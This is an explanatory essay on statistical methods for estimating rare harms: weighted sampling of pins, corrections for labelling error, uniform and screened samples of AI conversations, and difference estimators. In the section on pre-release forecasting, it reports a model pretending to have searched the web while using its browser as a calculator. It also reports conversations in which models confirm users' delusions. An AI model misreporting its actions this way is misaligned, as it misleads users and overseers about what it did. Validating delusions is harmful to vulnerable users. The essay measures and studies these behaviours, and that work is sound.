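Using the score with γ = 1 makes the interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, even though the effective sample size falls by more than half. For planning, Dobi and colleagues suggest calculating the interval's half-width as 1.96 × √(prevalence/effective sample size), which would wrongly predict an interval about 50% wider with the score than without it. Effective sample size is a poor guide to precision for the violation the score was built to find, but a much better one for a later class unrelated to the score, for which the 10,000 labels would be about as precise as 4,300 sampled by views alone.

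With γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled pins are violations, but the interval is almost three times as wide because the ratio's denominator, the estimate of total views, varies so much between samples. Low-scoring pins rarely enter the sample, and each one that does represents a very large number of views. Pinterest already knows the total from its logs. With the simulation's settings, dividing by the known total would make the interval at γ = 4 roughly half as wide as at γ = 1, although the sample would still be nearly useless for classes unrelated to the score.

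The best exponent also depends on how the scores relate to the probability of a violation. If the scores were true probabilities, the square-root rule would suggest γ = 1/2. In the simulation, the probability rises much faster than the score, which is why exponents of 1 and 2 do well. A pin with a score of 0.8 has about a 70% chance of being a violation, while one with a score of 0.2 has about a one in 100,000 chance. Another company's scores may behave differently, so it should run its own pilot, as Dobi and colleagues advise.

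They also made the scores less informative without changing the labels. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the intervals became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration. Pinterest monitors both the effective sample size and the number of violations found. The effective sample size hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the deterioration, but the number of violations found fell.

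In production, sampling by both views and score found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential.

### When the labels are wrong

Pinterest could afford to measure daily once it replaced most human labelling with language models. Dobi and colleagues report that the new process is about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human-only review, with decisions of similar quality.

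On pins labelled by policy experts, a majority vote of three models scored 1.8 points lower on the F-measure than a single trained reviewer in one policy area and 0.6 points lower in another. Individual models differed more. In the first area, the share of violations that Claude Opus 4.6 found was 14 percentage points lower than the reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's share was 4 points higher. Switching models could therefore change the measured prevalence even when nothing on the site has changed.

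For rare violations, false positives matter most. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 views are of violating pins, a prevalence of 0.1%. A labeller that recognises 90% of violations finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless views, it adds 999 false detections. More than half of its detections are then false, and the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. Missing half the violations would at worst halve the estimate, but false positives can multiply it many times as violations get rarer.

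Let r be the share of violations that the labeller recognises and f the share of harmless views that it wrongly flags. Then

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence).

Solving for the true prevalence gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f)/(r − f).

In the example, this is (0.1899% − 0.1%)/(0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%, the correct answer. But the correction is accurate only if the staff know f very precisely. If people check the labels on 10,000 randomly chosen harmless views, they should find about 10 false positives, give or take 3. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected prevalence a 95% margin of about 0.07 percentage points, when the true value is only 0.1%.

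Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the difference between model and human labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect.

If the labeller's mistakes vary with a pin's views or risk score, the staff must estimate r and f from the weighted sample. Suppose the labeller wrongly flags 2% of harmless high-scoring pins and 0.05% of the others, and that high-scoring pins make up 1% of views but 20% of the sample. The false positive rate is then 0.44% among sampled pins but only 0.07% among views. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and r is 90%, the measured prevalence is 0.16%, and subtracting 0.44% from it would give a negative prevalence. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by having people check a random part of the daily sample and weighting those checks by the same 1/p. A test set assembled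 by hand can't be corrected this way, because its items have no known chance of selection.

Human labelling can also change over time. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in reviewer training and procedures. The usual confidence intervals don't cover such changes, and YouTube warns that its intervals don't account for the quality of reviewers' decisions.

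### New segments and new violations

Pinterest's staff can reuse the labels from one sample to measure a known violation in many segments, because only the view counts change between segments. This works even for a segment nobody had planned for, as long as the records show which views belonged to it.

Measuring a new kind of violation requires relabelling the samples. Using a language model for this is much cheaper than a second round of human review, but staff have to check the model's error rates again for the new definition. Pinterest also limits how long it keeps its samples.

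The new estimate may also be imprecise. If the ratio from the simulation holds, 50,000 labels would measure a class unrelated to the score about as precisely as a simple random sample of 21,500 views. A sample of that size would contain about two cases of a class that makes up 0.01% of views. A month of stored samples would be equivalent to about 65 cases.

Questions about the number of pins, rather than views, are even harder to answer. The staff can estimate how many different pins break a new rule by counting each one drawn as 1/(mp), but a pin with one view is only a ten-thousandth as likely to be drawn as a pin with 10,000 views and the same score. Pins that nobody saw that day cannot be drawn.

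Relabelling is also necessary for a fair comparison when a company changes its rules. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised the violative view rate. Google's *Transparency Report* states that the rate will go up whenever the rules cover a new type of content. To find out whether viewers were seeing more gambling videos, YouTube would have to apply the new rule to a sample from before the change.

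## Conversations with AI models, 2024 to 2026

Pinterest samples risky pins more heavily and then corrects for this, as Dobi and colleagues describe. OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates from simpler designs, typically by drawing a uniform sample and having a language model label it. This was already cheap when *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

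If a class makes up 0.1% of the log, a uniform sample of a million conversations should contain about 1,000 members of it, enough to estimate its total with a relative standard deviation of about 3%. A company that can machine-label that many conversations gains little from sampling risky ones at a higher rate, unless the class is much rarer. The choice of unit, and any data the company removes before counting, can cause larger errors.

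### Sampling answers or conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. A language model summarises each sampled conversation, and software groups similar summaries into clusters.

Tamkin and colleagues sampled in two ways. For general figures on what people use Claude for, they drew a million conversations at random, each with the same chance of selection. To compare languages, they drew the model's answers at random and, if several came from the same conversation, kept only the latest. The second method favours long conversations because each answer gives the conversation another chance of being selected.

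The correction is simple if the staff record how many answers each conversation had. If software draws each answer independently with probability f, a conversation with L answers enters the sample with probability

1 − (1 − f)^L.

Suppose a log has 900 short conversations and 100 long ones, and the software draws 1% of all answers.

| Conversations | Answers in each | Inclusion probability | Expected number in sample | Each counts as |
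|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 short | 2 | 1.99% | 17.9 | 50.3 |
| 100 long | 40 | 33.1% | 33.1 | 3.02 |

Long conversations make up 10% of the log but 65% of the sample. Multiplying the last two columns gives 900 and 100 again.

This correction isn't enough for some classes, because under this method Clio's model received each transcript only up to the sampled answer. If a conversation of 40 answers turns harmful in the last one, it has a 33% chance of entering the sample, but the harm is visible only if the software drew that last answer, which has a 1% chance. Counting each visible case as 3.02 conversations would give only about 3% of the true total of such conversations. The staff should instead weight each visible case by 1 divided by the chance of seeing its harm. If the harm first appears in answer j, that chance is 1 − (1 − f)^(L − j + 1).

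Clio also hides small clusters to protect privacy. Most analysts see a cluster only if it includes enough different accounts and conversations, so a rare class can be in the sample but missing from the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool isn't useful for finding, for example, a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic's safety staff work without the minimum cluster size. They found a network of accounts using Claude to produce keywords for search-engine spam. The misuse was visible only across accounts. No individual conversation broke the company's rules, so a count of rule-breaking conversations would have missed the network.

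### Users and messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress, and the estimates depend heavily on the unit counted.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

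The first row's two figures, 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, can both be right even though they differ sevenfold. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of conversations with Claude, reports that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users that month. Its users were sending about 17.5 billion messages a week in mid-2025. The percentages therefore correspond to roughly 560,000 users and 1.75 million messages, or about three messages for each of those users. Because 0.01% is rounded, the true average could be from about 1.5 to 5.

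The second row is harder to interpret because its figures for users and messages use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

A rate for users also depends on the period it covers. In a stable group of users where 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the rate over four weeks would be about 0.28% if different people showed them every week, and 0.07% if the same people did.

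Staff can estimate the number of affected users from a sample of messages, but they need to know how many relevant messages each of those users sent. Suppose 90 users sent one such message each and 10 users sent 11 each, for a total of 200 messages. A one-in-ten sample contains on average 9 messages from the first group and 11 from the second. Counting each sampled message as 10 gives the correct number of messages, 200. To estimate users, the staff divide each 10 by the number of relevant messages that the user sent:

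9 × 10/1 + 11 × 10/11 = 90 + 10 = 100 users.

Labelling errors also affect the two rates differently. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and a single flag is enough to count a user. The measured share of messages rises by 0.001 percentage points, a tenth of the published 0.01%. But a typical user sends about 22 messages a week, so their chance of a false flag is about 0.022%, almost a third of the published 0.07% rate for users.

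OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low rates considerably, and that it has to accept some false positives to detect enough real cases. It gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the percentages.

### Samples of related units

Messages from the same user tend to resemble each other, so a second message from a user adds less information than a message from somebody new. Suppose staff draw users at random and read m messages from each. Let σ² be the variance of a single message's label and ρ the correlation between two messages from the same user. The sum of one user's labels has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so its variance is

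mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be for the same number of unrelated messages. If reviewers read 20 messages from each of 50 users and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 messages therefore give about as much precision as 150 unrelated ones.

The loss can be much greater with AI agents, which may take hundreds of actions in a single run. With 200 actions from each of 100 runs and a correlation of 0.1 between actions in the same run, the design effect is 20.9, so the 20,000 actions give about as much precision as 960 unrelated ones. Reading more actions from those runs could not raise that number above 100/0.1 = 1,000. Reviewers can get a more precise rate by reading fewer actions from each run and adding more runs.

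Small research datasets have the same problem. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes a benchmark built from people's real long-running conversations. Its main sample has 1,227 messages, with at least 32 from each participant, so it can include no more than 38 people. If the correlation between messages from the same person were 0.1, the sample would provide no more information than about 300 independent messages.

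An analyst can calculate a valid margin of error by treating each user or run as one unit, adding up the labels within each unit, and measuring how much these totals vary between units. If she treats the messages as independent instead, the estimate stays the same but the margin of error will usually be too narrow.

### A screen before the count

Sharma and colleagues studied how often conversations with Claude could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to let the model make their moral judgments and personal decisions. They drew 1,499,397 random conversations from one week in December 2025. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233, or about 7%, from "none" to "severe".

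Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. An example is a model confirming somebody's delusion that the government is plotting against them. They point out that at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

The sample is so large that chance adds little uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.076% runs from about 0.072% to 0.081%. Sharma and colleagues used Wilson's method, which stays reliable for small percentages, but their intervals don't account for classifier error. For example, they reported an interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for the 0.048% of conversations with signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. Wilson's formula gives the same interval when every label is treated as correct and all 1,499,397 conversations as independent.

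To test the screen, they ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The screen removed 11.7% of the conversations in which the larger model found moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. If it removed conversations with severe reality distortion at the same rate in the main sample, the corrected prevalence would be 0.076%/0.883, or about 0.086%, which is outside the interval.

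That correction is uncertain because the screen may miss relevant cases at different rates in the rated conversations and the main sample. The two sets clearly differ, since the screen removed 78% of the rated conversations but 93% of the main sample. It also deliberately removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent, so the study can't show how common the harms are in those.

In weighted sampling terms, the screen is a risk score with only two values. Conversations reached the larger model with probability 1 if the screen kept them and 0 if it removed them. Anthropic could give the 1,389,164 removed conversations a nonzero probability by also sending a random 50,000 of them to the larger model, each of which would represent about 28 removed conversations. This would increase the larger model's workload by 45%. If the screen had missed 150 severe cases, the estimate of that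 number would have a standard deviation of about 63.

Those 50,000 conversations would also make it possible to estimate the size of classes defined after the screen was built. If such a class had 1,500 members in the original sample and the screen had removed them all, its estimated total would have a standard deviation of about 200. At present, the class would appear to have no members.

However, using the larger model on so many irrelevant conversations could add false positives. Sharma and colleagues suggest the screen may have reduced false positives, but they didn't test this.

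Sharma and colleagues checked the larger model against a person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. The model matched the person exactly in 74% of the 350 ratings and was within one level in 96%. These figures don't show how often the model wrongly rates a conversation as severe. Wrongly rating just 1% of the screened-in conversations as severe would produce about 1,100 false cases, almost as many as the severe cases the study found. The researchers advise against treating their figures as precise.

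Their results could also help a company design a smaller sample for people to read. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. Under the square-root rule, reviewers counting these cases should read relationship conversations at nearly three times the rate of software conversations, or more.

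Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to rely on conversations that users had rated to study changes over the previous year. The harms became more common in these conversations, especially from about June 2025. But users chose which conversations to rate, so nobody knows each conversation's chance of being included. The increase could reflect a change in the model's behaviour, in what people confide to it, or in who leaves ratings.

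### Forecasting rates before a release

OpenAI has used samples of its logs to forecast how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Draw a uniform sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
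2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions that a grading model will use for each category, and estimate how common each category is.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the rates.

Sampling individual messages favours long conversations, as in Clio's second method. This study needs no correction for that because it samples answers and reports rates per 100,000 answers.

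Fixing the instructions in advance prevents the researchers from adjusting a category to fit the results. They also publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, then updated them after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. They later found they had entered one of the earlier model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and the correction made their method look worse.

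The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 categories of misbehaviour. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and API traffic. It also excludes conversations with OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. None of these had any chance of selection, so the rates may not apply to them.

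Across 60 combinations of category and model, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast can correlate highly with actual rates without predicting any change between models, because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, actual rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000. Calculated from the published rates for that model, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

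The simulation was more useful for categories whose rate had changed. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual tests, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests. Those tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

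Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Chance can't explain the difference, because 200,000 answers would contain about 70 cases at the actual rate and only three or four at the forecast rate.

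Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. A larger sample would not have helped, because it would have come from the same imperfect simulation.

They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The weekly variation is another reason for caution about Anthropic's 0.076%, because an interval calculated from a single week doesn't cover differences between weeks.

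Simulating agents is harder because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. The researchers tested such simulations on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees. They sampled the runs uniformly from those for which they had a complete copy of the code. A language model imitated the responses of the agent's tools so that the unreleased model couldn't damage real systems.

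Another model was then used to distinguish the real runs from the simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulating model could consult the original run, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

### New behaviours and very rare failures

Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new type of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations to detect it reliably. They assumed that the audit would detect any new type that appeared at least 10 times, and that there were at most 10 new types. They allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each type, to keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%.

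A type expected to appear 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or about 0.003%. The rule of three would give 3/700,000, about a seventh of that, but it applies to a single known class that reviewers recognise every time.

The audit found no new types. How much this proves depends on whether it would have recognised one after 10 appearances. The only evidence that it would have is that it detected calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 run after that model's release. Williams and colleagues note that this behaviour was relatively common.

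Much rarer failures can still matter at the scale of a popular chatbot. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance that at least one appears in a uniform sample of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks, and simulation better for showing the range of problems users are likely to meet. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more heavily where failures are likely and then correct for the uneven sampling, as Pinterest already does.

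Suppose, for example, that a log of 100 million conversations contains 10 such failures, and a risk score places 8 of them in the riskiest 1% of conversations. A grading model can label a million conversations. In the weighted design, half of these come from the riskiest 1% and half from the rest.

| | Uniform sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures found | 0.1 | 4.0 |
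| Chance of finding at least one | 10% | 99.6% |
| Standard deviation of the estimated total | 31 | 20 |

The weighted sample is almost certain to include a failure, but its estimate of the total is still poor. Low-scoring members cause 98% of the variance, and they also caused most of it in class B.

### Triage of agent runs

Companies that want to improve an agent often need useful examples more than totals. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) presents a low-compute method for choosing which agent runs developers should read. The software searches for signs such as a user rephrasing a request, an agent repeating the same failed action, or a user saying thanks, and combines them into a score without using a language model.

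The method was tested on runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Three experts judged whether each run would give a developer at least one plausible idea for improving the agent, without knowing how the run had been chosen.

| How the 100 runs were chosen | Informative runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 44–64% |
| At least 10 messages from the user | 74% | 64–82% |
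| By the combined score | 82% | 73–89% |

Developers using the score would therefore find about 1.5 times as many informative runs for the same amount of reading. Among runs in which the agent succeeded, 67% of those chosen by score were informative, compared with 41% of those chosen at random, so the advantage over random selection didn't come only from choosing more failed runs. The advantage over choosing long conversations is less certain, since a difference of 8 percentage points between two samples of 100 could easily be due to chance. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another.

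The 54% is an estimate for all the runs in the collection, while the 82% applies only to the runs selected using the score. Converting the 82% into a total would require knowing every run's chance of selection.

A company could get both good examples and an estimated total by using the score to set each run's chance of being sampled, then counting each sampled run as 1 divided by that chance.

*RealCompanion* keeps two samples separate. The first contains 1,227 messages, chosen without considering whether answering them required memory of earlier conversations. The second contains 373 messages that did require it, found by searching 11,581 unused messages. *RealCompanion* calculates rates for ordinary traffic only from the first sample. If 10% of those messages required memory, pooling the two samples would raise the figure to 31%. The dataset also records which group each message was drawn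 from, and this record stays the same even if a later check shows that the message belonged in another group.

### Auditing without the logs

Conversation logs are private, so outside researchers usually can't sample them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ask in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* whether public conversations could be used instead. They consider WildChat, a dataset researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

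Williams and colleagues had newer models rewrite the final answer in 100,000 random WildChat conversations. The resulting misbehaviour rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for spotting large differences between models but too inaccurate for measuring small ones.

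WildChat's users are not a random sample of ChatGPT's users, and their chance of taking part is unknown. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and found many requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a mix of topics very different from that in Claude conversations.

If a company publishes how common each topic is in its traffic, an auditor can use post-stratification to correct for the topic mix of a public dataset. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations about relationships and 0.1% of others. If relationships make up 5% of the public dataset but 10% of the company's traffic, the correction raises the estimated overall rate from 0.195% to 0.29%. Post-stratification by topic doesn't correct for differences within a topic, for example if people confide less when they know their conversations will be published.

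Some misbehaviour is visible only in a model's written reasoning, which companies often don't release. In the WildChat test, hiding the reasoning from the grading model increased the average error for categories of such misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Auditors can also study a model directly. The importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues needs no logs, but it requires the model's internal activations and output probabilities, so an outsider would need a model with downloadable weights or the developer's help. Methods like those Xun and colleagues tested could show auditors what a failure might look like before any user encounters it. Neither approach measures how often users create the conditions for a failure.

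An auditor can learn that only if the company does some of the work. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions so that other companies can measure the same harms. An auditor could likewise send a company her own instructions and receive only the counts, the sampling rates and a list of excluded traffic. If she also supplied the secret key for the hash function after the company had closed the log, the company couldn't choose which conversations entered the sample.

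## Machine labels corrected by human review, 2023 to 2026

A company may not need to sample its log if a language model can read every conversation cheaply. At Clio's 2024 price, reading all 1,000,000 conversations in the log would cost about $490. When a new class came up, the staff would write a definition, run the model and count the matches. The count would have no sampling error, so class C would be as easy to count as class A.

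The model may also label conversations as well as the reviewers do. For *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), two people and a classifier labelled the same set of users' conversations with AI models. The classifier agreed with one of the people more often than the two people agreed with each other, so it is hard to assume that a person's label is the correct one. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a measurement system that uses language-model labels as ground truth once experts have validated them, partly because tens of thousands of new human labels for each category would cost much more.

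But a complete count based on imperfect machine labels still has an error, and the count doesn't show how large it is. For a rare class, false positives alone can nearly double the count, as in the example of violating views.

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) gives an example from British police incident logs. Reviewers agreed with over 96% of the model's "no evidence" labels for each of four kinds of vulnerability, but the model still substantially overestimated how common all four were. Combining its labels from repeated runs didn't fix this.

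Published agreement rates are a poor guide to the error in a total because they depend on which items people checked. To get enough examples of a rare kind of answer, *The As-If Machine* (2026) added 100 answers that the model had already put in that category to a random sample of 100. Agreement between the model and one rater, corrected for chance, was 0.91 on all 200 answers but 0.71 on the random 100. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports 92.4% agreement between a model and a person on risk factors in AI conversations, but warns that this figure describes its targeted sample, not the general accuracy of the labels.

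### The corrected total

People can measure the machine's error by reading a random sample. Let f be the machine's label for a conversation (1 if it flags the conversation as a member of the class, 0 if it doesn't), y the reviewer's label, and p the inclusion probability. Then

corrected total = Σ f over the whole log + Σ (y − f)/p over the sample.

The second sum is an inverse-probability estimate of the machine's total error. The proof that the corrected total is unbiased is therefore almost the same as for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Each conversation enters the sample with probability p, so

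average of the corrected total = Σ f + Σ p × (y − f)/p = Σ f + Σ (y − f) = Σ y.

The machine's labels cancel, so the result holds even if the machine labels conversations at random. In a priority or VarOpt sample, the staff replace 1/p with max(1, τ/w).

The proof requires f to be the same whichever sample the staff draw. If they train the model on the 1,000 conversations they have reviewed and it memorises the answers, y − f is zero for every sampled conversation. The correction is then also zero, however many mistakes the model makes on the other 999,000. A company can prevent this by finalising the machine's labels before drawing the sample. It can also run the model later, for a new class, provided that nobody used the sampled conversations or their labels to train the model or write its instructions.

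The correction estimates the total the reviewers would have reached if they had labeled the whole log. If the reviewers share a misunderstanding of the definition, the corrected total will include the resulting error.

### 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations

Suppose a machine flags 1,500 of the 1,000,000 conversations. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged ones and 500 of the others, chosen at random. They find that 300 of the 500 flagged conversations they read belong to the class, and none of the 500 unflagged ones do.

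| Group | Conversations | Reviews | Each review counts as | Machine errors found | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 500 | 3 | 200 false positives | −600 |
| Unflagged | 998,500 | 500 | 1,997 | 0 missed cases | 0 |

The corrected total is 1,500 − 600 = 900. The flagged part of this estimate is precise, with a standard deviation of about 27, so about 850 to 950 of the flagged conversations belong to the class.

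The staff know much less about how many cases the machine missed. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on missed cases is 3/500 × 998,500, or nearly 6,000. The log could therefore contain more than seven times as many cases as the estimate of 900. The usual standard error never reflects this uncertainty when reviewers find no cases. If they had found one missed case, the estimate would have been 2,897.

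Reading more unflagged conversations, say 900 along with 100 flagged ones, would lower the bound on missed cases to about 3,300 and raise the standard deviation of the flagged part only to about 71. But the machine does very little to rule out cases that it can't recognise, since reviewers who read 1,000 random conversations without it and found no cases would have a bound of 3,000.

### From difference estimators to active inference

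Survey statisticians call the corrected total a difference estimator. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces it to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. They had no machine that could read text, so their predictions typically came from a statistical model applied to census or administrative records covering the whole population.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They combine a machine's predictions for a large dataset with a correction, which they call a rectifier, estimated from a small set of trusted labels. They acknowledge that their estimator of an average is the difference estimator, and Mozer shows that the two formulas are identical. The newer work also covers medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, and treats the machine as a black box.

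Correcting a machine's total with a human-reviewed sample is always valid, but it can be less precise than estimating from the human labels alone. Under Poisson sampling, the variance of the corrected total is Σ (y − f)²(1 − p)/p, where y is a record's human label (1 if it belongs to the class, 0 if not), f is its machine label and p is its probability of being sampled. Correct machine labels add nothing to this sum, while each wrong one adds 1/p − 1, the same amount that a class member adds to the variance of the estimate from human labels alone. With a uniform sample, machine labels improve precision only if there are fewer wrong labels than class members.

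If 1,000 of a million conversations belong to a class, a machine that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others makes 1,099 mistakes, of which 100 are missed members and 999 are false positives. With 1,000 uniform reviews, the corrected total has a standard deviation of 1,048, slightly higher than the 1,000 from the reviews alone. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) states that with a poor predictor, the variance approaches that of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, but this example shows that it can also be higher.

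*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) reduces this risk by multiplying every machine label by a number λ. At λ = 1 the staff use the machine labels in full, and at λ = 0 they ignore them. Survey statisticians already had this version too, as the generalised regression estimator. In the example, the best λ is 0.47, which lowers the standard deviation to 757. But the staff have to estimate λ from the reviews, and a uniform sample of 1,000 would contain only about two flagged conversations.

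Choosing which conversations to review helps more. Zrnic and Candès (*Active Statistical Inference*, 2024) use unequal inclusion probabilities and prove that the best probabilities are proportional to the square root of the expected squared error of the machine's label, given the information the machine has about the item. This applies Neyman's allocation to the machine's errors instead of to the class. The table shows the effect in the example.

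| How the company uses 1,000 reviews | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| Uniform sample, ignoring the machine | 1,000 |
| Uniform sample, correcting the machine's total | 1,048 |
| Uniform sample, correcting with the best λ | 757 |
| 500 flagged and 500 unflagged | 450 |
| 121 flagged and 879 unflagged (best split) | 358 |

The best split sends 88% of the reviews to conversations that the machine didn't flag, although only about one in 10,000 of those conversations is a missed case. Even with this split, reviewers find none of the 100 missed cases in about 92% of samples, and the estimates from those samples average 900.

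Zrnic and Candès have to approximate the expected errors because nobody knows them in advance. For yes-or-no labels, they sample in proportion to the machine's reported probability of error, without taking a square root. When errors are rare, this relies too heavily on the machine, just as sampling in direct proportion to a class's probability relies too heavily on a risk score.

"Active Statistical Inference" mixes a uniform sample into its design, as in Hesterberg's defensive mixture, with a default share of one half when the model learns as labels arrive. In tests on opinion surveys, census data and protein data, the method at best needed over 80% fewer labels than ordinary sampling.

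A company may want to train its labelling model on the same human labels that it uses for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) makes this possible by dividing the data into parts and labelling each part with a model trained on the others, so that no conversation's human label affects its own machine label. In the paper's tests, this method gave narrower confidence intervals than training on half of the labels and using the other half for the correction.

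### Disagreeing readers of tax records

Four studies from autumn 2026 tested methods for choosing what people should review. None used the log of a deployed AI system, so the results show how the methods behave but not how much labour they would save on such a log.

Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, asked how much of the money that American foundations and charities gave to universities was for research. The tax filings describe the grants in 121,070 distinct texts, such as "Cancer research" or "General support". A rule-based classifier and three language models each classified every text. Their totals for research still depended heavily on which classifier was used, ranging from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion for paid grants from 2020 to 2024.

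Three people independently read a weighted sample of 651 texts, then settled their disagreements about which texts named research. Koomullil used their labels to correct eight sets of machine labels, including combinations of the four machine readers. The corrected totals all fell between $13.4 billion and $13.8 billion.

The machine labels added little precision in this case. The human-reviewed sample alone gave an estimate of $13.45 billion, with a 95% interval of $12.7 billion to $14.2 billion, and correcting the best machine labels narrowed that interval by only about 5%. Koomullil had already stratified the sample by the three language models' votes, so the design had used most of the information in the machine labels.

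Agreement among the models was weak evidence that they were right. All three differed from the human reference on 3.8% of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their mistakes had been independent. A company that reviews only the conversations on which its models disagree would miss these errors.

Koomullil also worked out which texts people should read next. If a text covers m dollars and has a probability f of being about research, its expected squared error is m²f(1 − f). The best review probability is therefore proportional to

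m × √(f(1 − f)).

A text that covers $10 million and has a 50% chance of being about research gets the same priority as one that covers $50 million and has a 1% chance. For counting conversations, m is 1. If people are drawing a second sample from an earlier one, m is the number of conversations the record represents.

Koomullil tested the rule by hiding the human labels and revealing only those each method selected. With 100 labels, including those used to train the model, the rule's typical error in the total was 42% lower than that of sampling in proportion to dollars.

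The rule failed when the model's probabilities were overconfident. With a model that put nearly every text close to 0 or 1, the error at 100 labels was $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion for sampling in proportion to dollars. Splitting the sampling probabilities equally between the two rules reduced the error to $1.41 billion.

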